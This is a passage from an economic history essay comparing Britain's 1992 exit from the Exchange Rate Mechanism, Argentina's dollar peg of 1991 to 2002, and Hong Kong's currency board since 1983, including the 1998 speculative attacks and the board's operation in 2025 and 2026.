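The timing makes it very likely that the interview set off the attack. The remarks were common knowledge among traders, which let them coordinate, and also contained new information about how little help Britain could expect. But Naef's forecast is based largely on months when sterling was calm, so it would tend to predict more calm. The peg was already vulnerable if a few sentences could bring it down, and a close French vote four days later might also have done so.

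Eichengreen and Naef add a cause from outside Europe. The dollar fell by nearly 20% against the mark between July 1991 and September 1992, as the United States cut interest rates and Germany raised them. Investors leaving the dollar mostly bought marks, which pushed the mark up against other European currencies. Britain could have faced some of this pressure even if it had run its economy well.

### A failure or a correction

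The pound fell from above $2 to below $1.50 after the exit. The government cut interest rates and in October 1992 adopted an inflation target, which replaced the exchange rate as the guide for policy. The higher inflation and interest rates that Lamont predicted in his speech did not follow. The Independent (1993) reported that Treasury economists privately attributed the recovery almost entirely to leaving the ERM, while the government said otherwise in public. An official letter, listed as HM Treasury's *The Exchange Rate* (2005), called the devaluation "a blessing in disguise".

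The Conservatives did not share in the benefit. *Leaving the European Monetary System in 1992* (Bogdanor, 2016) says the exit destroyed their reputation for managing the economy, and they lost the 1997 election heavily. Major wrote a letter of resignation, but colleagues talked him out of sending it. Obstfeld had argued that the penalty for leaving a peg should fall on the policymaker rather than the public, and in Britain much of it did. The prospect of that penalty also helps explain why ministers stayed in the mechanism after the country had good reason to leave.

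Those who see the exit as a correction say Britain's mistake was staying in so long. Lamont's speechwriter argues that governments lose credibility by sticking to policies they cannot sustain, and gain it by changing to sensible ones. Naef thinks Britain could have stayed in, and blames the exit on both Schlesinger and Britain's hesitation over interest rates. Budd (2005), a Treasury adviser at the time, defends membership in *Black Wednesday* without regretting its end. He argues that the ERM imposed a discipline that brought inflation down and made the later inflation target possible. Tim Congdon and Derek Scott, two of the economists who comment on his lecture, have reservations about this.

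The case for seeing the exit as a correction is stronger, at least on the economics. Naef shows that Britain might have been able to stay, but not that it would have been better off with high interest rates in a recession. But Britain left in favourable conditions, with inflation already down and a new commitment ready within weeks, so its recovery is poor evidence that other countries can break a peg with as little harm.

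Britain left badly, even if leaving was right. The government had never said under what conditions it would leave, so it had to deny that it would until the last afternoon and spend its reserves to support the denial. In August, Lamont had tried to persuade Major to suspend membership. Suspending it then would probably have saved much of the £3.3 billion, although a leak of the plan could have started the attack on sterling early.

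## Argentina's convertibility regime, 1991 to 2002

In 1991 Argentina's government tried to make its currency peg as hard to leave as it could. British ministers, by contrast, could take sterling out of the Exchange Rate Mechanism in an afternoon, and few private contracts depended on their staying in. Argentina's peg lasted almost eleven years and ended in one of the worst economic crises in the country's history.

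### One peso, one dollar

Consumer prices in Argentina rose by 4,929% in 1989 and 1,345% in 1990, according to Steve Hanke's *Argentina Is No Turkey* (2001). The economy minister, Domingo Cavallo, responded with a peg to the dollar, which Congress passed into law in March 1991. The Convertibility Law (Congreso Nacional, *Ley 23.928, conocida como ley de Convertibilidad*, 1991) required the central bank to sell a dollar to anyone for 10,000 australes, then the currency, and to withdraw those australes from circulation. In 1992 a peso worth one dollar replaced the austral.

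Because the rate was set by statute, the government needed a public vote in Congress to change it. The law also required reserves worth at least 100% of the monetary base and pledged them as security for it, so a government that broke the parity would be taking something from everyone who held pesos. But the reserves could include Argentine government bonds payable in dollars, counted at their market value. According to Hanke's *On Dollarization and Currency Boards* (2002), the central bank's charter limited these bonds to a third of the backing at first and later to a tenth. The charter also let the central bank lend to commercial banks that were short of cash.

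The rules on private contracts mattered most in the end. The law amended the civil code so that anyone who borrowed dollars had to repay dollars. It also banned linking payments in australes to inflation, so people who wanted protection from inflation had good reason to write their contracts in dollars. Hanke noted in testimony published by the Cato Institute that most bank deposits and loans were in dollars by 2001. Borrowers who earned pesos but owed dollars were safe only while the parity held, and each new loan of this kind increased the damage a devaluation would do.

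Much of this exit cost was deliberate. *The IMF and Argentina, 1991–2001* (2004), by the International Monetary Fund's Independent Evaluation Office, explains that exit had to be costly for people to believe the promise at the start. The cost then grew as people arranged their finances around the fixed rate. In *Argentina's Financial Crisis*, de la Torre, Levy Yeyati and Schmukler (2002) say convertibility became a "master" contract on which many others rested.

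### Early success and the crisis of 1995

Monthly inflation fell from 27% in February 1991 to 2.8% in May. The central bank could no longer freely print money to cover the government's deficit, and the ban on indexed contracts kept past inflation from feeding automatically into new wages and prices. Output grew by an average of nearly 6% a year from 1991 to 1998. But Argentine prices kept rising faster than American ones for a while, and by the end of 1993 the peso had gained more than 50% in real terms against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners.

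The peg's first serious test came after Mexico devalued in December 1994. Savers feared that Argentina would be next, and bank deposits fell by nearly 20% within a few weeks. With a presidential election approaching, the government raised value-added tax from 18% to 21% and cut public-sector pay, which together tightened the budget by about 2% of GDP. The IMF supported the government with loans. Output fell by 2.8% in 1995, but the peg survived, and the economy grew by 5.5% in 1996 and 8.1% in 1997.

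The government had shown that it would bear a lot of pain to keep its promise. It had also been lucky, because the dollar was weak and foreign investors soon returned. Officials then strengthened the banks, and by 1998 the World Bank ranked Argentina's bank regulation second among the emerging economies it compared, tied with Hong Kong's.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office thinks 1996 and 1997 may have been Argentina's last chance to leave the peg without severe economic damage. Investors did not expect a large fall in the peso, so interest rates on pesos were close to those on dollars, and foreign money was flowing in. But the peg was popular, and President Carlos Menem's prestige depended on it. A government has little reason to give up a promise that appears to be working, even if giving it up then would do the least damage.

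### How keeping the rate became more expensive

Foreign lenders pulled back from emerging markets after Russia defaulted in August 1998. Argentina's export prices fell. In January 1999 Brazil, its largest trading partner, let its currency float, and a dollar soon cost about 70% more in Brazilian reais. The dollar was also rising against the euro, and the peso rose with it because of the peg. Between the end of 1996 and the end of 2000 the peso rose by 13% in real terms against the currencies of Argentina's trading partners, although Argentine prices were falling by then.

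| | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 | 2001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in output | 8.1% | 3.8% | −3.4% | −0.8% | −4.4% |
| Change in consumer prices | 0.3% | 0.7% | −1.8% | −0.7% | −1.5% |
| Government deficit, share of GDP | 2.1% | 2.1% | 4.2% | 3.6% | 6.2% |
| Public debt, share of GDP | 37.7% | 40.9% | 47.6% | 50.9% | 62.2% |
| Reserves at year end, billions of dollars | 22.3 | 24.8 | 26.3 | 25.1 | 14.6 |

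With the exchange rate fixed, Argentine goods could become cheaper abroad only if wages and prices at home fell. They fell by about 4% in three years. At that pace, if prices abroad were rising by 2% a year, Argentine prices would take almost four years to fall 13% relative to prices abroad. Meanwhile, the recession reduced tax revenue and the debt grew. Nearly all of the public debt was in foreign currency, so if the peso had lost half its value, the debt would have roughly doubled as a share of GDP.

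Private borrowers faced the same problem. Suppose a landlord in Buenos Aires collects 1,000 pesos a month and pays $600 of it on a loan. If falling prices bring the rent down to 750 pesos, the loan takes 80% of it instead of 60%. If the government instead devalues to 1.33 pesos per dollar, the rent stays at 1,000 pesos but the loan payment rises to 800, again 80%. A landlord with a peso loan would be better off with the devaluation, since his payments would stay at 60% of the rent. Dollar contracts took away most of this relief for borrowers who earned pesos, so they made leaving the peg more harmful without reducing the harm from falling prices under it.

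The commitment also made it hard to prepare for failure. Regulators could have made banks hold more capital against dollar loans to people who earned pesos. But as de la Torre and colleagues point out, such a rule would have signalled that the authorities thought a devaluation was possible. IMF staff studied an exit in August 1999 and concluded that it "would be extremely difficult, if not chaotic". They did not raise the matter with the Argentine government, partly because they feared that a leak would start an attack on the peso.

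### Measures that increased the doubt

Fernando de la Rúa became president in December 1999 after promising to keep the peg. By late 2000 private lenders had mostly stopped lending to his government. In January 2001 the IMF nearly doubled its commitment, to $13.7 billion, as part of a package that the government advertised as almost $40 billion. The plan assumed that the economy would grow 2.5% that year and that private lenders would return by about the end of March. Interest rates fell for a few weeks, but the government missed its budget targets. A new economy minister, Ricardo López Murphy, proposed cutting the deficit by about 1% of GDP and had to resign within about two weeks.

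De la Rúa then brought back Cavallo, the minister who had created the peg. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office reports that the appointment calmed depositors at first. Currency traders seem to have been less reassured. By 23 March, according to Hanke's chronology, the extra annual interest that investors demanded to hold pesos instead of dollars for 30 days had jumped from 0.5 to 19.3 percentage points.

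In April Cavallo proposed to tie the peso to a basket of half dollars and half euros. The economic case was good, since only about 15% of Argentina's trade was with the United States. To avoid a sudden devaluation, the change would take effect only when a euro was worth a dollar. But the promise had been one peso for one dollar without conditions, and its author was now proposing to change it. Within days the government also replaced the head of the central bank, Pedro Pou, who was known for his independence.

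By the time Congress passed the basket law in June, Cavallo had announced a scheme that gave exporters part of the benefit at once. If a euro was worth 85 US cents, the basket would be worth 7.5% less than a dollar, so the government would pay exporters a subsidy of that size and charge importers a matching duty. The scheme amounted to a small devaluation for trade while the official rate stayed at one to one. Investors took it as an admission that the official rate was no longer viable.

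Early that month the government had also swapped bonds with a face value of $29.5 billion for ones that fell due later. The IMF staff review *Lessons from the Crisis in Argentina* (2003) calculates that the swap cut payments due from 2001 to 2005 by $12.6 billion, at an implicit interest rate of more than 17% a year. The economy was shrinking, so the government could hardly expect to repay its debts on such terms. The swap postponed some payments but gave lenders more reason to expect a default.

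In July domestic lenders refused the government any more credit, and Cavallo announced a zero-deficit policy. Whenever revenue fell short, the government would cut all spending except interest proportionally, including wages and pensions. Congress made this law at the end of the month. The policy was meant to show that Argentina could manage without new loans, but it also revealed that nobody would lend. Few people thought voters would tolerate the cuts for long, the same doubt about persistent pain that Masson and Drazen describe. On 17 July the premium on 30-day pesos reached 88.7 percentage points a year, or about 7.4% for one month. Investors would want roughly that much if they saw a one-in-four chance of a 30% devaluation within the month.

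The recession was deepening all year, so the timing does not prove that each measure caused the rise in doubt that followed it. The clearest cases are the basket and the export scheme, which changed the exchange rate promise itself.

The government also weakened the banks. From April 2001, they could count government bonds towards the liquid assets they had to hold, and public-sector debt rose from 17.9% to 27.2% of their assets over the year. Anyone who expected the government to default now also had a reason to withdraw their savings, even those in dollars.

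### The run, the default and the end of parity

Large withdrawals resumed in July. In September the IMF raised its commitment by $8 billion and paid out $5 billion of it at once, but this helped only briefly. In November the government persuaded domestic banks and pension funds to exchange $41 billion of bonds for loans that paid at most 7%.

Between 28 and 30 November depositors withdrew more than $3.6 billion, about 6% of all deposits. On 1 December Cavallo limited withdrawals to 250 pesos a week per account and restricted transfers abroad. For most savers this ended convertibility in practice, since they could no longer freely withdraw the pesos they had a legal right to exchange. A few days later the IMF announced that it could not complete its next review, which cut off further loans. More than 20 people died in the protests that followed, and de la Rúa resigned on 20 December.

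On 23 December an interim president announced a default. On 3 January 2002 Eduardo Duhalde, the fifth president in three weeks, announced the end of the peg. He had been one of the signers of the 1991 law. Congress repealed the parity on 6 January and set an official rate of 1.40 pesos per dollar for most trade. The government let the peso float in February. A dollar cost as much as 3.90 pesos by June and about 3.40 at the end of the year.

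The government then had to decide what to do about the dollar contracts. At 3.40 pesos per dollar, the landlord in the example would owe 2,040 pesos a month but collect only 1,000 in rent. In February the government converted private bank loans into pesos at one to one, but converted dollar deposits at 1.40 and linked them to inflation. A bank with $100 of these loans and $100 of deposits was now owed 100 pesos but owed its depositors 140. The government promised the banks about $9 billion in bonds to fill the gap, which passed much of the cost to taxpayers, and the banks had little left to lend.

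Output fell by about 11% in 2002, bringing the total decline since 1998 to nearly 20%. Unemployment rose above 20%, and poverty increased sharply. Prices rose by 41% during the year. Public debt went from 62% of GDP to about 135%, mainly because the peso had fallen. The current account moved from a deficit of $4.5 billion to a surplus of $9.6 billion because imports had halved, not because exports had grown. Signs of recovery appeared early in 2003, about a year after the exit. Britain, which had no dollar contracts to unwind, did much better after leaving its peg.

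### The IMF's part

In October 1998 the head of the IMF called Argentina's recent experience "exemplary". The country had missed its annual deficit targets every year since 1994, and the IMF had kept granting waivers. The IMF's Independent Evaluation Office considers this weak enforcement a more serious mistake than the gaps in the IMF's analysis.

It criticizes the loan of January 2001 less, because although the chance of success was low, any alternative would have been expensive and Argentina had coped well in 1995. In this view, the IMF's error was to lend without deciding what would count as failure and how it would respond. Private lenders had not returned by the spring and the government had missed its first-quarter targets, yet the IMF paid out another $1.2 billion in May.

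The September decision is much harder to defend. At a senior staff meeting about a week earlier, even the optimists put the chance of success at 20% to 30%, and a clear majority opposed the loan. Management went ahead, partly because it worried about a backlash in Latin America if the Fund abandoned a country that had followed its programmes for a decade. The Evaluation Office recommends that the IMF begin any such rescue with "stop-loss rules", criteria for judging whether the plan is working and when to change it.

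### Budgets, overvaluation or the peg

Economists disagree about what mainly caused the collapse. Michael Mussa, a former chief economist of the IMF, blamed the government's failure to control its budget. Other obligations, such as court-ordered pension payments, added over 2% of GDP a year to the debt from 1993 to 1999 but were left out of the deficit, which looked moderate at about 2% of GDP in good years. Provincial governments spent freely because much of their revenue came from federal taxes. If Argentina had run surpluses in the boom, it could have borrowed to get through the recession.

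Others, including Martin Feldstein, emphasised that the peso was overvalued. Hanke disagreed, arguing that exports had grown in every full year of the peg except 1999 and that the peso was close to fair value on the Big Mac index, which compares hamburger prices across countries. In the spring of 2000 three investment banks estimated that the peso was overvalued by 7%, 13% and 17%. The Big Mac index is a poor guide to whether a country can pay its foreign debts once lenders withdraw. In 1998 Argentina borrowed almost 5% of GDP from abroad, and its exports were so small relative to the economy that doing without these loans would have taken a large fall in the real exchange rate.

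These explanations conflict less than they appear to. A public debt of 41% of GDP would not have been alarming in a country that borrowed in its own currency and exported a lot, but Argentina borrowed in dollars, and its foreign debt averaged more than four times its annual exports over the decade. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office concludes that the weakness lay in combining the peg with the government's budget policy. The IMF's staff review agrees that the combination was central, and calculates that by mid-2001 the government would have needed a budget surplus before interest of about 8% of GDP just to keep its debt ratio from rising. Argentina had not come close to such a surplus in the good years.

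De la Torre and colleagues describe a trap in which an overvalued currency held back growth, slow growth made the debt harder to service, and the debt drove away the foreign money that had supported the currency. They argue that the government should have replaced the peso with the dollar before 2001, and that this would probably have prevented the bank run. Savers would have had no devaluation to fear, and nobody would have rewritten their contracts. They admit that this is hard to prove and that falling prices would still have hurt borrowers. The government would also still have owed more than it could easily repay, and its default would have hurt banks that held its bonds. Dollarization might therefore have made the crisis milder, but it probably would not have prevented it.

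### Whether Argentina had a currency board

In *Why Argentina did not have a currency board* (2008), Hanke instead argues that economists wrongly blame currency boards for the collapse of a system that was never one. He is right about the law. Unlike an orthodox board's law, Argentina's fixed the rate only for the central bank's sales of dollars, allowed government bonds among the reserves and set no upper limit on the reserves.

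In practice the backing was usually strong. Pierre-Richard Agénor and Peter Montiel stated that foreign-currency cover stayed at 100% except in the 1995 crisis (cited in Schuler 2005). The Dallas Fed wrote that Argentina's policy had operated "very much as a currency board would have".

Hanke instead examines whether the monetary base moved one for one with reserves, as it does under an orthodox board. He estimates that from 1991 to 2001 Argentina's central bank typically offset 59% of changes in reserves by adjusting its domestic assets, so a loss of $100 million would have shrunk the base by only about 41 million pesos. This is compatible with full backing, because a central bank with spare reserves can offset part of an outflow and still hold a dollar for every peso.

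The same estimates cast doubt on whether these departures caused the collapse. By Hanke's measure, Hong Kong and Lithuania offset 73% of such changes and Bulgaria 76%, and none of those pegs collapsed. The dates do not fit well either. In February 2001, after more than two years of recession, Argentina's foreign reserves were worth 193% of its monetary liabilities. They first fell below the legal minimum of 90% that year on 25 July, eight days after the premium on pesos had peaked. Later in the year, when the peg was already in doubt, the central bank lent nearly $4 billion to commercial banks and more than tripled its holdings of government bonds, which probably drained reserves faster.

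Stricter rules would not have protected the banks. Deposits were about $60 billion in November 2001, several times the country's reserves. An orthodox board could not have lent to banks that ran short of cash, so those banks might well have closed sooner. It would also have done nothing about the public debt, the dollar loans or the slow fall in wages.

Hanke's earlier writing weakens his case further. In a March 2001 article he defended convertibility as a system run by currency-board rules, in which balance-of-payments crises "can't spin out of control". He had, however, criticised the law as unorthodox since 1991, and in the same article he warned that a dollar-euro basket would serve as cover for a devaluation and that removing Pou would be a disaster. He was right that tampering with the promise would destroy confidence in it, but his claim that a purer board would have avoided the crisis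 has much less support.

### What the high exit cost achieved

The high cost of leaving the peg did help at first. A softer promise might not have stopped hyperinflation, since several earlier attempts had failed, and the government might not have raised taxes just before the 1995 election if leaving had been easy. But inflation was low by then, and the IMF's staff review finds little reason for keeping the fixed rate after that point. The cost of leaving kept growing because every new dollar loan added to it. Even so, investors never fully trusted the peg, and they demanded extra interest on pesos throughout the decade, especially in turbulent times.

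From 1999, the expected damage from leaving the peg mostly delayed the exit. Each time officials considered leaving, they judged the immediate damage too great and waited, and the debt was larger the next time they considered it. Output fell by about 8% in the three years before the exit and by another 11% in the year after it, so a large part of the loss came while the government was still keeping its promise to maintain the peg. Reserves fell by more than $11 billion between the end of 1999 and the end of 2001, despite the IMF's loans.

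Delay caused only part of the damage in 2002. Converting loans and deposits at different rates made it worse, and a government with a plan might have handled the contracts better. An exit in 1999 would also have been painful, and nobody can say exactly how much less painful. But both IMF reviews conclude that waiting made the collapse more expensive. Savers, workers and taxpayers bore most of that cost. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office adds that the money the Fund lent in 2001 to postpone the exit could have covered part of the cost of leaving.

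## Hong Kong's currency board since 1983

Hong Kong has kept its currency board for 43 years, through a property crash, a long fall in prices and several speculative attacks. Its legal commitment was weaker than Argentina's. In August 1998 the government defended the peg by buying shares, which no currency board's rules call for.

### The panic of 1983

In 1983 Hong Kong was a British colony with a floating currency and no central bank. Britain and China were negotiating over its future after 1997. The Hong Kong dollar fell from 6.5 to the US dollar at the start of the year to 9.6 on 24 September, according to the South China Morning Post, and shops began refusing Hong Kong dollar notes. An official of the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, which runs the board today, recalls in its book *The Linked Exchange Rate System* (2013) that he saw a crowd outside a supermarket that would not leave until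 trucks brought new supplies at midnight.

*One country, two currencies* (Rognes and Schenk, 2022) shows from government and bank archives that hardly anyone in authority wanted a currency board. On 8 September 1983 the government pressed the banks to raise interest rates by three percentage points, but HSBC, the largest bank, objected, and they agreed on 1.5. John Greenwood, an economist at an investment firm, had published a plan for a fixed exchange rate, and on 25 September officials hinted at the plan in a public statement. People then expected a peg, and the government thought it riskier to disappoint them than to adopt one.

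HSBC's head of economic research wrote that "political anxiety cannot be cured by monetary credicine", his word for credibility used as medicine. The bank's deputy chairman warned that the currency board plan formally covered only banknotes, but that in practice the government would be guaranteeing deposits too. The governor had a secret plan to replace the Hong Kong dollar with sterling if it collapsed.

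On 15 October the government announced that it would link the currency to the US dollar from the 17th, at a rate of 7.80. Advisers had favoured about 8. The government also abolished a tax on interest from Hong Kong dollar deposits. In the first week the overnight interest rate reached 40% a year, and within a few weeks the currency was trading close to 7.80.

The peg probably wasn't the only thing that helped the currency. The day before the announcement, Margaret Thatcher wrote to the Chinese premier, signalling that Britain might accept an end to its administration of Hong Kong. The talks between Britain and China then went better, and HSBC thought this had helped the currency as much as the peg had.

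### Fifteen years of official discretion

At first the fixed rate applied only to banknotes, not to bank deposits. Two commercial banks issued the notes, and for every HK$7.80 they issued, they had to pay one US dollar into the Exchange Fund, which holds the government's reserves. In theory, people would keep the market rate close to 7.80 by trading notes against deposits. If a US dollar cost HK$7.90 in the market, someone could exchange HK$78,000 in notes for US$10,000 and sell that for HK$79,000. But the two banks would have borne the loss, and they threatened to charge fees to anyone who tried this on a large scale.

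Officials therefore held the rate mainly by buying and selling currency, usually after agreeing on tactics with HSBC. Latter (2007) describes this in *Rules versus discretion in managing the Hong Kong dollar, 1983-2006*. He helped manage the system in the 1980s and later became the HKMA's deputy chief executive, and he writes that officials preferred to give the impression that the mechanism was working by itself. From 1988 they could have extended the fixed-rate promise to the balances that commercial banks hold with the Exchange Fund. Instead they spent ten years steering those balances and short-term interest rates as they saw fit. As late as March 1998, Joseph Yam, the HKMA's chief executive, said that he did not want to show his cards to speculators.

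### The attacks of 1997 and 1998

Several Asian currencies fell in 1997 after Thailand gave up its peg in July. Speculators then borrowed Hong Kong dollars and sold them, expecting Hong Kong to be next. Banks' balances with the HKMA were very small, so even modest sales caused a severe shortage of cash. On 23 October the overnight interest rate reached nearly 300% a year, according to the HKMA's *Coping with Financial Turmoil* (1998). The HKMA had caused part of the rise by restricting banks' access to its overnight loans. A rate of 300% a year is about 0.8% a day, so borrowing for one day to bet on a 10% devaluation made sense only if the chance of one that day exceeded about one in twelve. The speculators gave up with heavy losses, but share prices also plunged.

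Further attacks followed in January, June and August 1998. By August the speculators had found a way to profit even if the peg held. Yam (1998) describes what he believed they were doing in *Defending Hong Kong's Monetary Stability*. International bodies such as the World Bank had issued Hong Kong dollar bonds and swapped the money for US dollars with hedge funds. This gave the funds over HK$30 billion, borrowed for one or two years, so they no longer had to worry about overnight interest rates. They had also bet on a fall in share prices with an estimated 80,000 futures contracts.

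If the speculators sold their Hong Kong dollars all at once, interest rates would jump and shares would fall. Holding the HK$30 billion cost them about HK$4 million a day, and every 1,000-point fall in the share index would earn them HK$4 billion, enough to cover more than two and a half years of that cost. Unlike speculators in the crisis models, who gain only if the peg breaks, they relied on the peg holding, because the currency board's response to an outflow would raise interest rates and push down share prices.

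Yam was defending his own decisions, and the number of contracts is an estimate. Alan Greenspan, then head of the US Federal Reserve, doubted that anyone could reliably distinguish manipulation from ordinary speculation. The funds may simply have thought that Hong Kong shares and the Hong Kong dollar were overpriced, which was a reasonable view in a recession.

The government responded first in the currency market, using its foreign savings to buy more than HK$30 billion that speculators were selling. It needed the Hong Kong dollars to cover an unexpected budget deficit. Because it would spend them at home, the monetary base hardly changed and interest rates did not jump.

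On 14 August 1998 the Hong Kong government began buying shares and share futures. It spent HK$118.1 billion, or about US$15 billion, according to *Hard Lessons and Radical Reforms*, a chapter of the government's yearbook. Trading reached a record HK$79 billion on 28 August, when that month's futures contracts expired, according to *How Hong Kong survived the 1998 financial crisis* (2019) by CGTN, the Chinese state broadcaster. The Hang Seng Index closed at 7,829, and funds that had bet on lower prices lost money.

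Donald Tsang, the financial secretary, later said that his only other choices were exchange controls and giving up the peg. The South China Morning Post's *Take the praise for boldness* questions whether he needed to buy the shares, but notes that they doubled in value within two years. Yam (2000) recalls the operation with mixed feelings in *The wicked month of August*, despite its enormous profits.

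Those profits do not prove that the purchases were wise, since the government would have lost heavily if markets had kept falling. Standard & Poor's lowered Hong Kong's credit rating, citing the intervention. Figures reported by The Independent suggest that American fund managers sold about a fifth of their Hong Kong shares in August, so the government's buying also helped investors who wanted to leave. The speculators had other troubles too, as Russia defaulted during the same fortnight and the large hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management nearly collapsed in September. Hong Kong's purchases probably shortened the attack, but nobody can say whether the peg would have broken without them.

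### The changes of September 1998

The HKMA wanted to make a repeat less profitable, so on 5 September it announced seven measures, two of which mattered most. The HKMA's *Strengthening of Currency Board Arrangements in Hong Kong* (1998) sets out all seven.

The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA) explicitly promised to sell US dollars to any licensed bank at HK$7.75 each, with the bank paying from its balance at the HKMA. The HKMA moved this rate to HK$7.80 in small steps over 500 days, finishing in August 2000. A submission to Hong Kong's legislature pointed out that the government had earlier rejected a very similar proposal.

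The other change let banks borrow overnight from the HKMA as often as they liked, with Exchange Fund bills and notes as security. Foreign reserves already backed these debts of the Exchange Fund, so the HKMA argued that lending against them did not break the currency board's rule. A bank could borrow at the HKMA's base rate against the first half of its holdings. Against the rest it paid at least five percentage points more, so a large outflow would still raise interest rates.

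Within days of the new system's introduction, a mid-September rumour about the exchange rate caused an outflow, and forecasts showed banks' combined balance falling to minus HK$7.5 billion. According to the government yearbook's chapter *Financial and Monetary Affairs*, the overnight rate rose from about 5.5% to 9.25%; eleven months earlier it had reached nearly 300%.

Lower interest rates during an attack make it cheaper to bet against the currency, and investors may take them as a sign that the authorities fear the pain of high rates. In the South China Morning Post's *HKMA reform poses worry*, the secretary for financial services concedes that people might read the measures that way and lose confidence in the peg. Investors do not seem to have done so, since interest rates fell back towards American levels over the following months.

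### Whether the board is automatic

Critics had long argued that Hong Kong did not have a true currency board, and the government's share purchases in 1998 seemed to support them. Latter disagrees, because the board's rule covers only the monetary base and the reserves behind it. The government bought the shares with money held outside the board's account and did not create new Hong Kong dollars beyond what the rule allowed. In his view, a government can run a strict board and still use its other savings as it pleases.

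This is a good defence of the bookkeeping, but it doesn't show that the peg was automatic. The government stepped in to avoid the very high interest rates and further fall in shares that following the rule would have caused. The peg's survival therefore depended partly on officials' judgement and on having more money than a textbook board, which could not have spent HK$118 billion on shares with reserves of 105% of its monetary base.

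Hong Kong's law also leaves officials more freedom than Argentina's did. It sets the 7.80 rate for the certificates that back the banknotes, but the promise to exchange banks' balances is HKMA policy. The HKMA can change that policy as long as it follows the financial secretary's instruction to keep the currency stable at around 7.80. The Basic Law, Hong Kong's constitution since 1997, requires the currency to remain convertible but does not set a rate. Its drafters considered whether to specify a fixed or floating rate and decided that the question did not belong in the document.

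### The 2005 reform and the system today

After 1998 the HKMA promised to stop the currency from falling below 7.80 but set no limit on how far it could rise. This became a problem in 2003, when investors bought Hong Kong dollars hoping that China would raise the value of the renminbi and Hong Kong would follow. The Hong Kong dollar rose to 7.71, and the HKMA sold HK$66.7 billion over 2003 and 2004 on days it chose. Some traders took the lack of a stated limit as a sign that the HKMA was considering a revaluation.

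A committee advising the HKMA had repeatedly rejected a limit on how far the Hong Kong dollar could rise, partly for fear of helping speculators, but it changed its mind in May 2005. Since then the HKMA has promised to buy US dollars at HK$7.75 and sell them at HK$7.85. It also kept the right to trade inside this band, and used it a week later. Latter sees no convincing reason to keep that right, though he doubts it does harm.

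HKMA's *Revisiting the design and operation of the Linked Exchange Rate System* (2022) explains what happens at the limits of the trading band. When the Hong Kong dollar strengthens to 7.75 per US dollar, banks can sell US dollars to the HKMA, which credits their balances with new Hong Kong dollars. This lowers interest rates and makes the currency less attractive to hold. The reverse happens when it weakens to 7.85.

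The Hong Kong dollar reached both limits of its trading band in 2025. In early May, strong demand pushed it to 7.75 per US dollar several times, and the HKMA supplied about HK$129 billion. Interest rates in Hong Kong then fell far below US rates, so investors borrowed Hong Kong dollars to buy US dollars (a carry trade). On 26 June the currency reached 7.85. The HKMA bought HK$9.42 billion that day, which reduced banks' combined balance from about HK$173.5 billion to HK$164.1 billion (HKMA, 2025).

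Investors accepted less interest on Hong Kong dollars than on US dollars even when the currency was at the weak edge of its band. They would hardly have done so if they expected a devaluation, so the weak exchange rate was probably not a sign of an attack on the peg. The band also makes the carry trade safer, in which investors borrow Hong Kong dollars to hold US dollars at a higher interest rate. Someone who borrows at 7.85 Hong Kong dollars per US dollar can lose at most about 1.3% on the exchange rate if the currency rises to 7.75, the strong edge of the band. An interest rate gap of three percentage points would earn that back in about five months.

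The same pattern returned in 2026. The Business Times' *Hong Kong dollar nears weak end on low volatility, cheap rates* (2026) reports that low local interest rates were weakening the currency in June. Financial News' *Hong Kong just raised rates into a year of strong economic growth* (2026) reports that the HKMA raised its base rate to 4.25% on 17 September, the first increase in more than three years. The HKMA had little discretion, because a formula sets the base rate at either half a percentage point above the bottom of the US Federal Reserve's target range or an average of local interbank rates, whichever is higher. The Federal Reserve had raised the bottom of its range to 3.75% the day before.

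By 14 October the Hong Kong dollar was at 7.8477 to the US dollar, 0.0023 from the weak-side limit, according to METROHK's *港元逼近弱方保證 日圓轉強影響旅遊* (2026). The HKMA left the base rate unchanged on 29 October and warned that carry trades could weaken the currency further, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Holds Base Rate at 4.25% After Fed Keeps Rates Steady* (2026). By 7 December the Hong Kong dollar had moved back to about 7.834.

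The HKMA has ample reserves to keep its promise. At the end of October 2026, the Exchange Fund held foreign assets of HK$3,633.0 billion against a monetary base of HK$2,094.7 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Exchange Fund Adds HK$57 Billion in Foreign Assets in October* (2026). That is 173% of the base, down from 178% in July (HK$3,694.5 billion against HK$2,080.1 billion). Only part of these assets formally backs the base. The law firm Timothy Loh reports that the designated backing was about 110% of the base in autumn 2025. The remaining assets include the government's savings.

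However, the reserves are much smaller than the deposits that people could try to convert. Xinhua's *Hong Kong's foreign currency reserves stay at 437.1 bln USD* (2026) puts reserves at about 36% of a broad measure of Hong Kong dollar money that includes bank deposits. HSBC's 1983 warning still applies, although higher interest rates would discourage many depositors from converting.

### What keeping the peg cost

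Many of Hong Kong's neighbours let their currencies fall in 1997 and 1998, which made their exports cheaper. Hong Kong could match them only by cutting its own wages and prices. Yam said in October 1998 that asset prices had fallen by about 50% in less than a year. Consumer prices fell by about 15% between late 1998 and 2004. Unemployment rose from just over 2% in 1997 to more than 8% in 2003. Home prices dropped by more than 60% from their 1997 peak.

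Suppose a family bought a flat for HK$5 million in 1997 with a mortgage of HK$3.5 million. After a 60% fall, the flat was worth HK$2 million, but the fall did not reduce the family's debt, and their pay may have gone down. Deflation also raised the real cost of loans. When prices fall by 3% a year, a loan at 5% has a real interest rate of about 8%.

Hong Kong's mortgages were mostly in its own currency, so a devaluation would have helped these borrowers instead of ruining them as it did in Argentina. The government therefore had more reason to devalue than governments usually have under this kind of commitment, but it still kept the peg.

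The peg caused only part of this damage. Hong Kong also suffered from a worldwide slowdown in 2001 and the SARS epidemic in 2003, and property had become extremely expensive before 1997. The peg had probably contributed to the property boom, however, because it brought in American interest rates that were low compared with Hong Kong's inflation. A floating currency would have fallen in 1998, so wages and prices would have had to adjust less. But by keeping the peg, Hong Kong avoided the risk of a sudden collapse in its currency and banks. The damage from such a collapse is impossible to estimate because it never happened.

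### Why the peg survived

Economists have offered many reasons for Hong Kong's success, and most of them applied at the same time. Comparing Hong Kong with Argentina helps test some of them.

| | Hong Kong | Argentina |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign reserves compared with money issued by the authority | 173% in October 2026 | 193% in February 2001 |
| Share of changes in reserves that the authority offset, as estimated by Hanke | 73% | 59% |
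| World Bank ranking of bank regulation, 1998 | Tied for second | Tied for second |
| Fall in consumer prices | About 15% in under six years | About 4% in three years |
| Government finances | Large savings, little debt | Debt of 62% of GDP in 2001, mostly in foreign currency |
| Outside support | Standing offer from mainland China | IMF loans, which stopped in December 2001 |

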